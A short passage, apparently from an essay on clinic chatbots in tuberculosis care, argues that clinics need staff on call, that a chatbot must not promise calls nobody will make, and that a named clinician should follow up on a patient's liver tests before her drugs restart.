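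All this requires someone on call. In the Argentine trial, one man waited 12 days for a reply about running out of medicine. A clinic that can't staff a phone at weekends should tell patients so when they first use the chatbot, and the chatbot must never promise a call if nobody will make it.

On Monday, a named nurse or doctor at the clinic should call the hospital and the patient, get her liver test results and decide when she can restart her tuberculosis drugs. If she is still off them, the clinic should give her a date for the next blood test before the call ends.
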